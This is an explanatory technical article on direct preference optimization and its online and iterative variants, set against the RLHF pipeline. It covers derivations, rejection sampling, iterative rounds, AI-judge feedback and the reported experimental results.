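# Online and iterative DPO as a return to on-policy reinforcement learning

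## What RLHF required and what DPO removed (to mid-2023)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. RLHF trains a second network to score answers, then repeatedly has the language model write answers, scores them and adjusts the model. DPO in its original form removes the scoring network and the need to generate answers during training. It trains the language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with the better answer marked, using a loss much like that of an ordinary classifier.

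From 2023 onwards, researchers restored parts of RLHF that DPO had removed. They sampled new answers from the model during training and had a reward model, another AI system or the model itself pick the better ones. These variants are called online DPO and iterative DPO. Whether they amount to reinforcement learning depends on what RLHF contained and what DPO removed.

### The RLHF pipeline

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A well-documented early case of RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

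The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it served as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which the policy had to stay close to.

Next came the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the company's models, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model of 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, and trained it to output one number per response. To turn numbers into predictions about people they relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ for every response and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference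 between two rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half; a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, a fact on which the whole derivation of DPO will turn. The network $r_\phi$ learns by maximum likelihood, with $y_w$ for the chosen and $y_l$ for the rejected response:

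$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In cross-validation, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That is near the ceiling, since the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

The last step was reinforcement learning proper. The policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts for which nobody had supplied labels, and the reward model scored them. Rafailov and colleagues give the objective in its usual form:

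$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy would drift toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

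The expectation in this formula is over responses sampled from the policy, and because each word is a discrete choice, the score cannot be differentiated through the sampling. Policy-gradient methods instead sample a response, compare its reward with the expected reward, and raise or lower the response's log probability in proportion to the difference. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. The expected reward came from a *value function*, another network, initialised from the reward model. Training therefore required four networks (policy, reference policy, reward model, value function) and text generation throughout the run.

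Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues point out that one can repeat the reward-model and PPO steps, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. The scores for the policy's fresh samples were therefore based mostly on human judgements of its predecessors' outputs, which matters for later disputes.

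### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins from the same objective and solves it on paper. Rafailov and colleagues write the KL divergence as an expected log ratio and divide through by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

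Now define a normalising constant for each prompt, and with it a new distribution:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With these, the expression becomes $\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)\big]$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

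As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The trick is to read it backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function is thus a log ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model looks only at reward differences within one prompt, so this term, with its impossible sum, cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains no reward function at all. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the optimal one stood, fit by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

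$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is called the *implicit reward*. Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Widening the gap between the two is enough to lower the loss, so the chosen response can itself become less likely. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in practice both probabilities fall, and the rejected one falls further.

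An example with two answers shows how $Z$ cancels. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $Z$ is about 2.28, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.35 and B about 0.65. The implicit rewards are about −0.41 and 0.59. Neither equals the true reward, but their difference is exactly 1, as it is for the true rewards, and preference comparisons depend only on that difference.

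### Where an exact optimum and full coverage come in

The derivation is correct as algebra, but it leans on two idealisations at different steps.

The closed form for $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum over what Rafailov and colleagues call "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning every possible distribution. A real language model has a limited number of weights and cannot represent all of these distributions. DPO needs the closed form because the inversion from policy to reward holds only at the unrestricted optimum, whereas PPO does not need it because it moves towards the best policy that the network can express.

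Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that when the network cannot express the required policy, DPO finds the expressible reward function nearest to the true one, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and a policy with a single adjustable weight, which can only raise the first response at the expense of the second or the reverse. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the first. The second response, which is the best, loses probability, and the average reward falls below where it started, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. Policy optimisation against the true reward would have moved the weight the other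 way. The example is deliberately tiny and its analysis assumes a large $\beta$, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in large models.

DPO requires coverage in two places. First, the inversion divides by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so the reference policy must give every response a positive probability, a condition Rafailov and colleagues state in their appendix. A language model meets it formally, but most good answers to a hard prompt may have probabilities so small that nobody will ever sample them. The second requirement matters more. It arises at the last step, which replaces a relation that holds for all pairs with an average over the pairs in a dataset. The loss therefore constrains the implicit reward only on responses in the data. The policy's probabilities for other responses change as a by-product of training, and no term in the loss corrects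 them. Rafailov and colleagues claim statistical consistency for DPO only "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution".

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy from the same data if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the policy class contains the solution. This result holds whatever the data cover, so poor coverage does not by itself make DPO and RLHF differ. Under these ideal conditions, coverage determines whether both methods find the policy that people would like best or both miss it.

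*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the substitution into Bradley-Terry is valid only if the optimal policy gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The algebra does not require this. The reward gap equals $\beta$ times the *change* in log odds from the reference policy to the optimal policy, and this change can favour the better response even when the final odds do not. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response a hundred times as likely as the better one, and the reward gap multiplies the odds of the better response by ten. The optimal policy then still makes the worse response ten times as likely. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the policy continues to produce mostly the rejected response. But the RLHF optimum has the same defect, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the defect comes from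 the KL penalty combined with a bad reference policy.

### Four components, of which DPO kept one

For the purpose of counting what later variants restored, RLHF as of 2022 comes apart into four components:

- (a) the assumption that a scalar reward explains people's preferences;
- (b) a separate reward network, trained on comparisons;
- (c) sampling from the policy during training;
- (d) a policy-gradient estimator with a value function.

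DPO kept the scalar reward. Its derivation assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and the subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is meant literally. Lambert remarks that readers often miss this and think DPO trains a policy without any reward model.

The assumption that a single score explains preferences is a strong one, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways it fails. Preferences can be cyclic when different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators can differ in ways that pairwise data cannot identify. Pooling annotators' rankings can be enough to create a cycle. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of scores reproduces these majority preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*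 (2026) points to recent work that traces part of the error of score-based models to such cycles in pooled preferences. RLHF and DPO share this weakness, and fresh samples do not fix it as long as a single score still ranks them.

DPO removed the other three components. It has no separate reward network (b), but it still fits a reward, which it stores in the policy's own weights. The 2023 wording on this point varied slightly. The ICML workshop abstract of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) listed "fitting a reward model" among the things DPO made unnecessary. The full paper's abstract omits this item, and the main text more exactly describes DPO as avoiding fitting "an explicit, standalone reward model".

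The DPO paper's abstract describes the method as "eliminating the need for sampling from the LM during fine-tuning". The paper's standard recipe still involves sampling once, before training, to get two responses per prompt from the reference policy for people to label.

DPO does not need the policy gradient (d), and Rafailov and colleagues call the method "RL-free". In their analysis, the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a value function. Omitting it from a policy-gradient update makes the estimates noisy, while learning it with a network adds another hard optimisation problem. DPO avoids both problems because the term cancels in its loss.

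### The original evidence

Three sets of experiments supported the claim that DPO's simplification did not reduce performance. In the most controlled set, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, and compared the reward each method obtained at a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

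The Reddit summarization experiments used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. In dialogue experiments using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, DPO performed about as well as a computationally demanding baseline that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

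This is decent evidence at small scale (no model exceeded 6 billion parameters), but it has weaknesses. In the sentiment task, DPO was trained on pairs sampled from its own reference policy and labelled without human error, which is about as close to the derivation's assumptions as an experiment can get. The dialogue task had no working PPO model for comparison. The publicly available one did no better than the untrained base model, so the 128-answer baseline was used instead. The summarisation result is stronger evidence because the pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model.

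Rafailov and colleagues were unsure how widely their result would generalise. PPO had used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO could not do. They closed by asking, among other questions, whether "self-labeling from the DPO policy" could make similar use of such prompts. The trained policy would answer them, the answers would be ranked by its implicit reward, and the policy would be trained again. This would bring back sampling (c) without a reward network (b) or a policy gradient (d). They also asked what over-optimisation, in which the labeller's score keeps rising while true quality falls, looks like in DPO, and whether a slight late drop in their dialogue results was an example.

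### Offline, online and on-policy

Training is *offline* if all responses and labels exist before it begins, and *online* if new responses are generated and labeled during training. Data are *on-policy* if they come from the current policy rather than an older version of it or another model. A run that fetches new responses every hour from a stronger model is online but off-policy. DPO on pairs sampled from the reference policy is offline, but its data are on-policy at the first update, when the policy and the reference policy are still the same model. The data become increasingly off-policy as training changes the policy.

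*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) describes the range between offline and online training by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses.

| Regime | When the generating model is refreshed | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | never | infinite |
| Iterative DPO | after each of a few large rounds, typically a full pass over the data | large |
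| Semi-online DPO | every $s$ updates; Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 | in between |
| Online DPO | at every update | 1 |

The DPO loss is the same at every setting because it has no term for the source of the responses. PPO tolerates only slightly outdated samples, and only after a correction. Independently of $s$, one can keep the reference policy frozen throughout or replace it with a newer model at each refresh. If it is replaced, the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its original starting point.

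### Two choices that changed together

The reward can be a separate network or implicit in the policy, and either kind can be used with old or fresh responses.

| | Responses fixed before training | Responses sampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model** | a reward model ranks stored responses, and the DPO loss trains on the pairs | RLHF with PPO |
| **Implicit reward** | DPO as published in 2023 | the DPO policy ranks its own new responses |

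People or an AI judge can also label fresh responses, which restores sampling without a trained reward model. RLHF and the original DPO are in opposite corners of the table, and they also use different optimisers. When DPO scored 61% on Reddit summaries and PPO 57%, DPO had no reward network or fresh samples, and it used a different estimator and set of prompts. The four-point gap reflected all of these differences together, and the same is true of the gap in any later comparison where PPO scores higher. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter has to keep the loss fixed and change only the source of the responses, or keep the responses fresh and change only what scores them.

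## The reward model returns in repeated rounds of DPO (2023)

Between September and December 2023, three groups became the first to change where DPO's training pairs come from. They kept DPO's loss but used a reward model to build the new pairs. The most cautious design replaces the old pairs with ones made from a single batch of new responses, generated before training. In the other two, each newly trained model generates responses for the next round.

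### Sampling from an estimate of the best policy

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that because DPO aims to estimate the optimal policy $\pi^*$, its preference pairs should ideally come from $\pi^*$. In practice, the pairs come from whatever models the annotators were judging, or at best from the reference policy. Without a reward model, DPO has no way to obtain pairs closer to $\pi^*$.

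A later survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), overstates this problem by saying that DPO "theoretically requires" pairs from the optimal policy. The DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts the labels of given pairs, and the formula behind it holds for any two responses, as Liu and colleagues observe. With unlimited data that cover every response, and a network able to express $\pi^*$, any source of pairs leads to the same policy. The source matters when data are finite or the network is too limited, because the fit is then best where the pairs are dense. This happened in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, where the most frequent comparison decided which answer DPO promoted.

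The remedy, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), starts by training a reward model on the old human comparisons. It then exploits the closed form from DPO's own derivation, in which the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. To sample from such a distribution, draw responses from the reference policy and keep each with a probability proportional to its weight. If the scale is set so that the best-scoring candidate always survives, the rule is

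$$P(\text{keep } y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels again. If four candidates score 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.5, their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.003. A very large $\beta$ keeps every candidate and reproduces the reference policy, while a $\beta$ near zero keeps only the top scorer. The latter is best-of-$n$ sampling, which relies entirely on the reward model. Liu and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

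Liu and colleagues ran one round. The supervised model, which also served as the reference policy, generated 64 responses per prompt. The sampling procedure kept eight of them, and the reward model labelled the four pairs they formed. The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the reward model was T5-XXL, with 11 billion. The reward model compared two responses side by side and agreed with held-out human labels 73% of the time on Reddit summaries and 70% on dialogue. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for $\beta$ when sampling but 0.05 in the loss, which fits poorly with the theory because the loss no longer targeted the policy that the samples came from.

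They also trained an intermediate model on pairs sampled directly from the reference policy and labeled by the reward model, with no rejection step. The table shows how often an AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, preferred each model's response over the dataset's target text.

| Task and policy | DPO on the original human-labelled pairs | Reference-policy samples, reward-model labels | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
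| Summaries, 770M | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Summaries, 11B | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Dialogue, 11B | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

The last two columns differ only in the choice of responses, which adds 0.4 to 3.5 points. Between the first and second columns, the responses, labels and prompts all change. On dialogue, these changes account for most of RSO's lead over DPO, 14 to 16 points, before any rejection sampling.

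Human raters, who picked the best of three responses, also favoured RSO over DPO, by 48% to 21% on summaries and by 31% to 15% on dialogue. But on summaries they chose the intermediate model only 10% of the time, about half as often as DPO, although the AI judge had ranked it above DPO. New samples and a reward model therefore improved summaries, in the raters' view, only when the samples also came from near the estimated optimum.

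Liu and colleagues argued that the gains arose because comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a policy learns better from an explicit reward model than from raw comparisons. In the smaller experiments, the reward model was also 14 times the size of the policy, which may have helped. The gains remained when the two were the same size, but shrank to one point on summaries. Liu and colleagues call RSO an offline method, which it is by the definition used here.

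### Iterative DPO, step by step

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, let the trained model write the next batch of responses. They were at Meta, proposing a loss of their own called Pairwise Cringe, and they gave DPO the same repeated treatment as a comparison. They named the result iterative DPO. In general form, it runs as follows:

1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current sampler, which at the outset is the supervised model or a model already trained with offline DPO.
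2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. Discard the rest.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, with or without the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Replace the sampler with the newly trained policy.
6. Repeat from step 1.

Take the four responses that scored 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8. The first and the last form the pair. Write $m$ for the margin, the difference between their implicit rewards. At the start of the round the policy and the reference policy agree, so both log ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. The gradient of the loss is

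$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. Suppose that after some updates the log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The weight has fallen to 0.378, so this pair pulls on the policy about a quarter less than it did at first.

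Pairing the best response with the worst discards the middle two, and the DPO loss ignores the size of the gap between the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.9 corresponds to a 95% chance that people prefer the first response, but the loss treats the preference as certain and keeps widening the margin past 2.9 if training lasts long enough. A policy-gradient method could instead weight all four responses by their distance from the mean score of 0.75. If RSO kept two of the four, it would most likely keep the 2.1 and the 1.4, and the policy would learn to tell a very good response from a good one. Pairing the best with the worst makes the label less likely to be wrong, but it teaches the policy a coarser distinction.

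Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that teach models to follow instructions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. Their first round was ordinary offline DPO on 10,000 human comparisons. The resulting model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 unlabeled instructions, and AlpacaFarm's reward model scored them. The second round trained on both the old and new pairs. An AI judge compared the outputs with those of OpenAI's older Davinci-003 model on 805 prompts. The win rate rose from 50.2% after the first round to 53.6% after the second, averaged over three runs. An existing PPO model reached 48.5%, and two rounds of Pairwise Cringe reached 54.7%.

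A new round can inherit the sampler, the starting weights and the reference policy from the last one, or only some of these. Xu and colleagues started each Cringe round from the supervised model and ran iterative DPO "in the same manner", so the second round used the first round's model only to generate responses. They do not specify the reference policy for DPO, which their own loss does not need because it has no KL term. It was presumably the supervised model.

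The second round added fresh responses, a reward model and twice as many new prompts as the first round had used, so any of these could have contributed to the 3.4-point gain. Iterative DPO, like PPO but unlike offline DPO, can use unlabelled prompts, and some of its gain may come from the extra prompts alone.

### Three rounds with the labeller held fixed

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) arrived at much the same loop through a theoretical argument in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that no finite dataset can cover the enormous space of possible responses, so a learner should collect new comparisons as it improves. In their algorithm, two policies each generate a response, and people label the pair. One policy is the best that can be learned from all the data so far. The other, which provides a contrast, can be the reference policy if the old data are broad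 enough, and otherwise should explore where the learner is most uncertain. Large RLHF projects were already collecting comparisons repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team, who gathered comparisons on their newest models roughly every week.

Their main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, supplied every label in place of human annotators. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 pairs of responses written by a fine-tuned copy of the same base model. The iterative version used 25,000 of these pairs in its first round and added 52,000 new ones over rounds two and three, each with one response from the latest policy and one from the initial model. Every round retrained the initial model, which also served as the reference policy, on all the pairs collected so far.

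This is a cleaner comparison than either of the earlier ones. Both sides use the same loss, labeller and number of labels, and the main difference is that iterative DPO trains on some fresh responses. Offline DPO scored 2.15 and iterative DPO 2.67, as measured by UltraRM relative to the initial model. On prompts from a different dataset, the scores were 1.71 and 2.46. GPT-4, judging 100 prompts, preferred the iterative model 42 times and the offline one 13 times, with 45 ties. Xiong and colleagues had also helped the offline baseline by using UltraRM to pick its best checkpoint. However, UltraRM both labelled the training pairs and measured the result, so its scores cannot reveal faults in the labeller. GPT-4's judgements on the 100 prompts are the only outside check.

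Xiong and colleagues also ran RSO, which scored 2.25, and found that it rejects too many samples. If the typical response falls short of the best one by 1 point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the chance of keeping a sample is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. A budget of 64 candidates, or of the 8 to 24 they used, is far too small to approximate the target distribution. They therefore approached it in stages, training a first policy with $\beta = 0.5$, sampling from it to train a second with 0.3, and sampling from that to train a third with 0.1. At each stage the sampler is already close to the next target, so far more samples are kept.

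This multi-step RSO scored 2.59. Its labels came from a learned reward model without access to UltraRM's labels for the new responses, but it achieved about 85% of the improvement over offline DPO that fresh UltraRM labels had brought. At this scale, an imperfect reward model was enough to get most of the gain from fresh samples. Xiong and colleagues suggest, much as Liu and colleagues do, that this is because a reward function is simpler than a policy and so can be learned more accurately from the same number of comparisons.

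Xiong and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference policy throughout, and they contrast this with a 2024 model from the company Snorkel, whose developers moved the reference to the latest policy at every round. The difference is easy to work out for an idealised case, with a fixed reward and exact optimisation in each round. If the reference moves, each round multiplies the previous policy by the same factor:

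$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}$$

When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ end where a single round at about 0.033 would have. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, so with enough rounds the reward dominates. If the reference policy is fixed, the target stays the same and further rounds only improve the estimate of it.

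### Three of the four components

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | Rounds | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | the supervised model, filtered towards the estimated optimum | a reward model trained on the old comparisons | 1 | supervised model |
| Iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues | the model from the first round | AlpacaFarm's reward model | 2, the first on human-labelled pairs | probably the supervised model |
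| Iterative DPO, Xiong and colleagues | the latest policy and the initial model | UltraRM-13B in place of people | 3, the first on existing pairs | initial model |
| Multi-step RSO | the policy from the previous stage | a learned reward model | 3 | initial model |

DPO kept the scalar reward (a). Iterative DPO restores the separate reward network (b) and sampling from the policy (c), but it samples in a few large batches, whereas PPO samples continuously. RSO restores the reward network but samples only from the supervised model. In the algorithm as Xiong and colleagues state it, people do the labelling, so it requires sampling from the policy but not a reward network, which the experiments use for convenience.

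None of these methods uses the policy-gradient estimator and its value function (d), which is the main argument for calling them a simplification of RLHF and not a return to it. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the technical reason. RLHF has to estimate its gradient from samples, whereas the DPO loss on a given pair has a gradient that can be computed exactly. Within a round of iterative DPO the pairs are fixed, and training remains a classification problem. The work can also be done in stages, generating all the responses, then scoring them, then training, without holding InstructGPT's four networks in memory together.

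However, as Guo and colleagues point out, the reward model learned from responses that older models wrote and now has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. The mismatch between old data and new policy has moved from the policy's training set to the reward model's. PPO with a fixed reward model has the same problem, so iterative DPO is no worse than classic RLHF in this respect, but it loses part of the advantage that fresh sampling seemed to offer.

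The 2023 experiments already show signs of reward over-optimisation. When Liu and colleagues ran RSO with a different loss on the summarisation task, its win rate rose from 92.4% to 93.4% according to the training reward model but fell from 71.9% to 69.3% according to PaLM 2-L. Over the three rounds of Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, the average response grew from 161 to 263 tokens, though responses from offline DPO already averaged 241. In a larger run with a 7-billion-parameter model, their win rate against GPT-4 was 30.5%, or 24.2% after correcting for length, and they suspected that UltraRM favoured long answers.

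Working in rounds allows the reward model to be corrected by collecting human comparisons on the newest responses before the next round. Xiong and colleagues recommend this and consider a fixed reward model second best. Xu and colleagues kept their reward model fixed after the policy had changed, but they used only one round of new samples, so the error had little time to build up.

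## AI judges and self-labelling in place of a reward model (2024)

In February 2024, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed online AI feedback (OAIF). It replaces the fixed reward model, which becomes less accurate as the policy changes, with a general-purpose language model that picks the better of two new responses. Other groups that year had the policy label its own responses.

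### A language model as judge at every update

OAIF repeats a short cycle:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which of the two is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on this pair, treating the responses and the label as fixed data.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

This is online DPO in the strict sense, with $s = 1$. An AI judge makes it practical. Guo and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, far more than people could label during training.

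The judge's prompt describes a good answer, shows the two candidates and ends where the next token should be "1" or "2". For summaries the criteria are coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Guo and colleagues read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two tokens and rescale them to sum to one. Language models tend to favour a response for its place in the prompt, so each pair goes to the judge twice, once in each order, and the two results are averaged:

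$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{“1”}\mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{“2”}\mid B \text{ first})\big]$$

Suppose the judge gives response A a 0.7 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The verdict would change with the order, but the average is 0.55, so A wins. A judge that gave 0.7 to whichever response came first, regardless of content, would average 0.5. The DPO loss then uses only which response won, not the averaged probability.

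The policy in most experiments was Google's PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 sizes the team used, and the judge was the largest, PaLM 2-L. The tasks were Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and two sets of Anthropic dialogues, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Offline DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs that came with each dataset. Guo and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint, and three human raters compared the outputs and scored them from 1 to 5.

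| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Mean scores, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

Online training also beat offline training with two other losses for preference pairs, IPO and SLiC. On TL;DR, online IPO beat offline IPO by 64.81% to 3.71%, and online SLiC beat offline SLiC by 71.43% to 1.59%. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates as it overfitted the fixed pairs, while online DPO's kept rising.

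Raters also chose among four methods on TL;DR. They picked online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) 3%; the other 26% were ties. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on an AI's preferences, here those of PaLM 2-L. Online DPO's responses were much longer than the others', and raters often favour length, but they still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length.

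### How much of the gain came from the judge

Online DPO used fresh responses labelled by PaLM 2-L, while offline DPO used old responses labelled by people, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A further experiment on TL;DR kept the sampling fresh and varied only the size of the judge. Gemini Pro, another Google model, estimated how often online DPO won against each alternative.

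| Judge | Against the supervised model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With a judge the size of the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, though human raters put the two about level, with mean scores of 3.41 and 3.46. So fresh responses did not make up for weak labels on this task, and much of the 63.74% depends on having a strong judge. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can teach a stronger policy because choosing between two answers is easier than writing one. These comparisons do not include offline DPO on old pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L, which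 would settle how much fresh sampling contributes.

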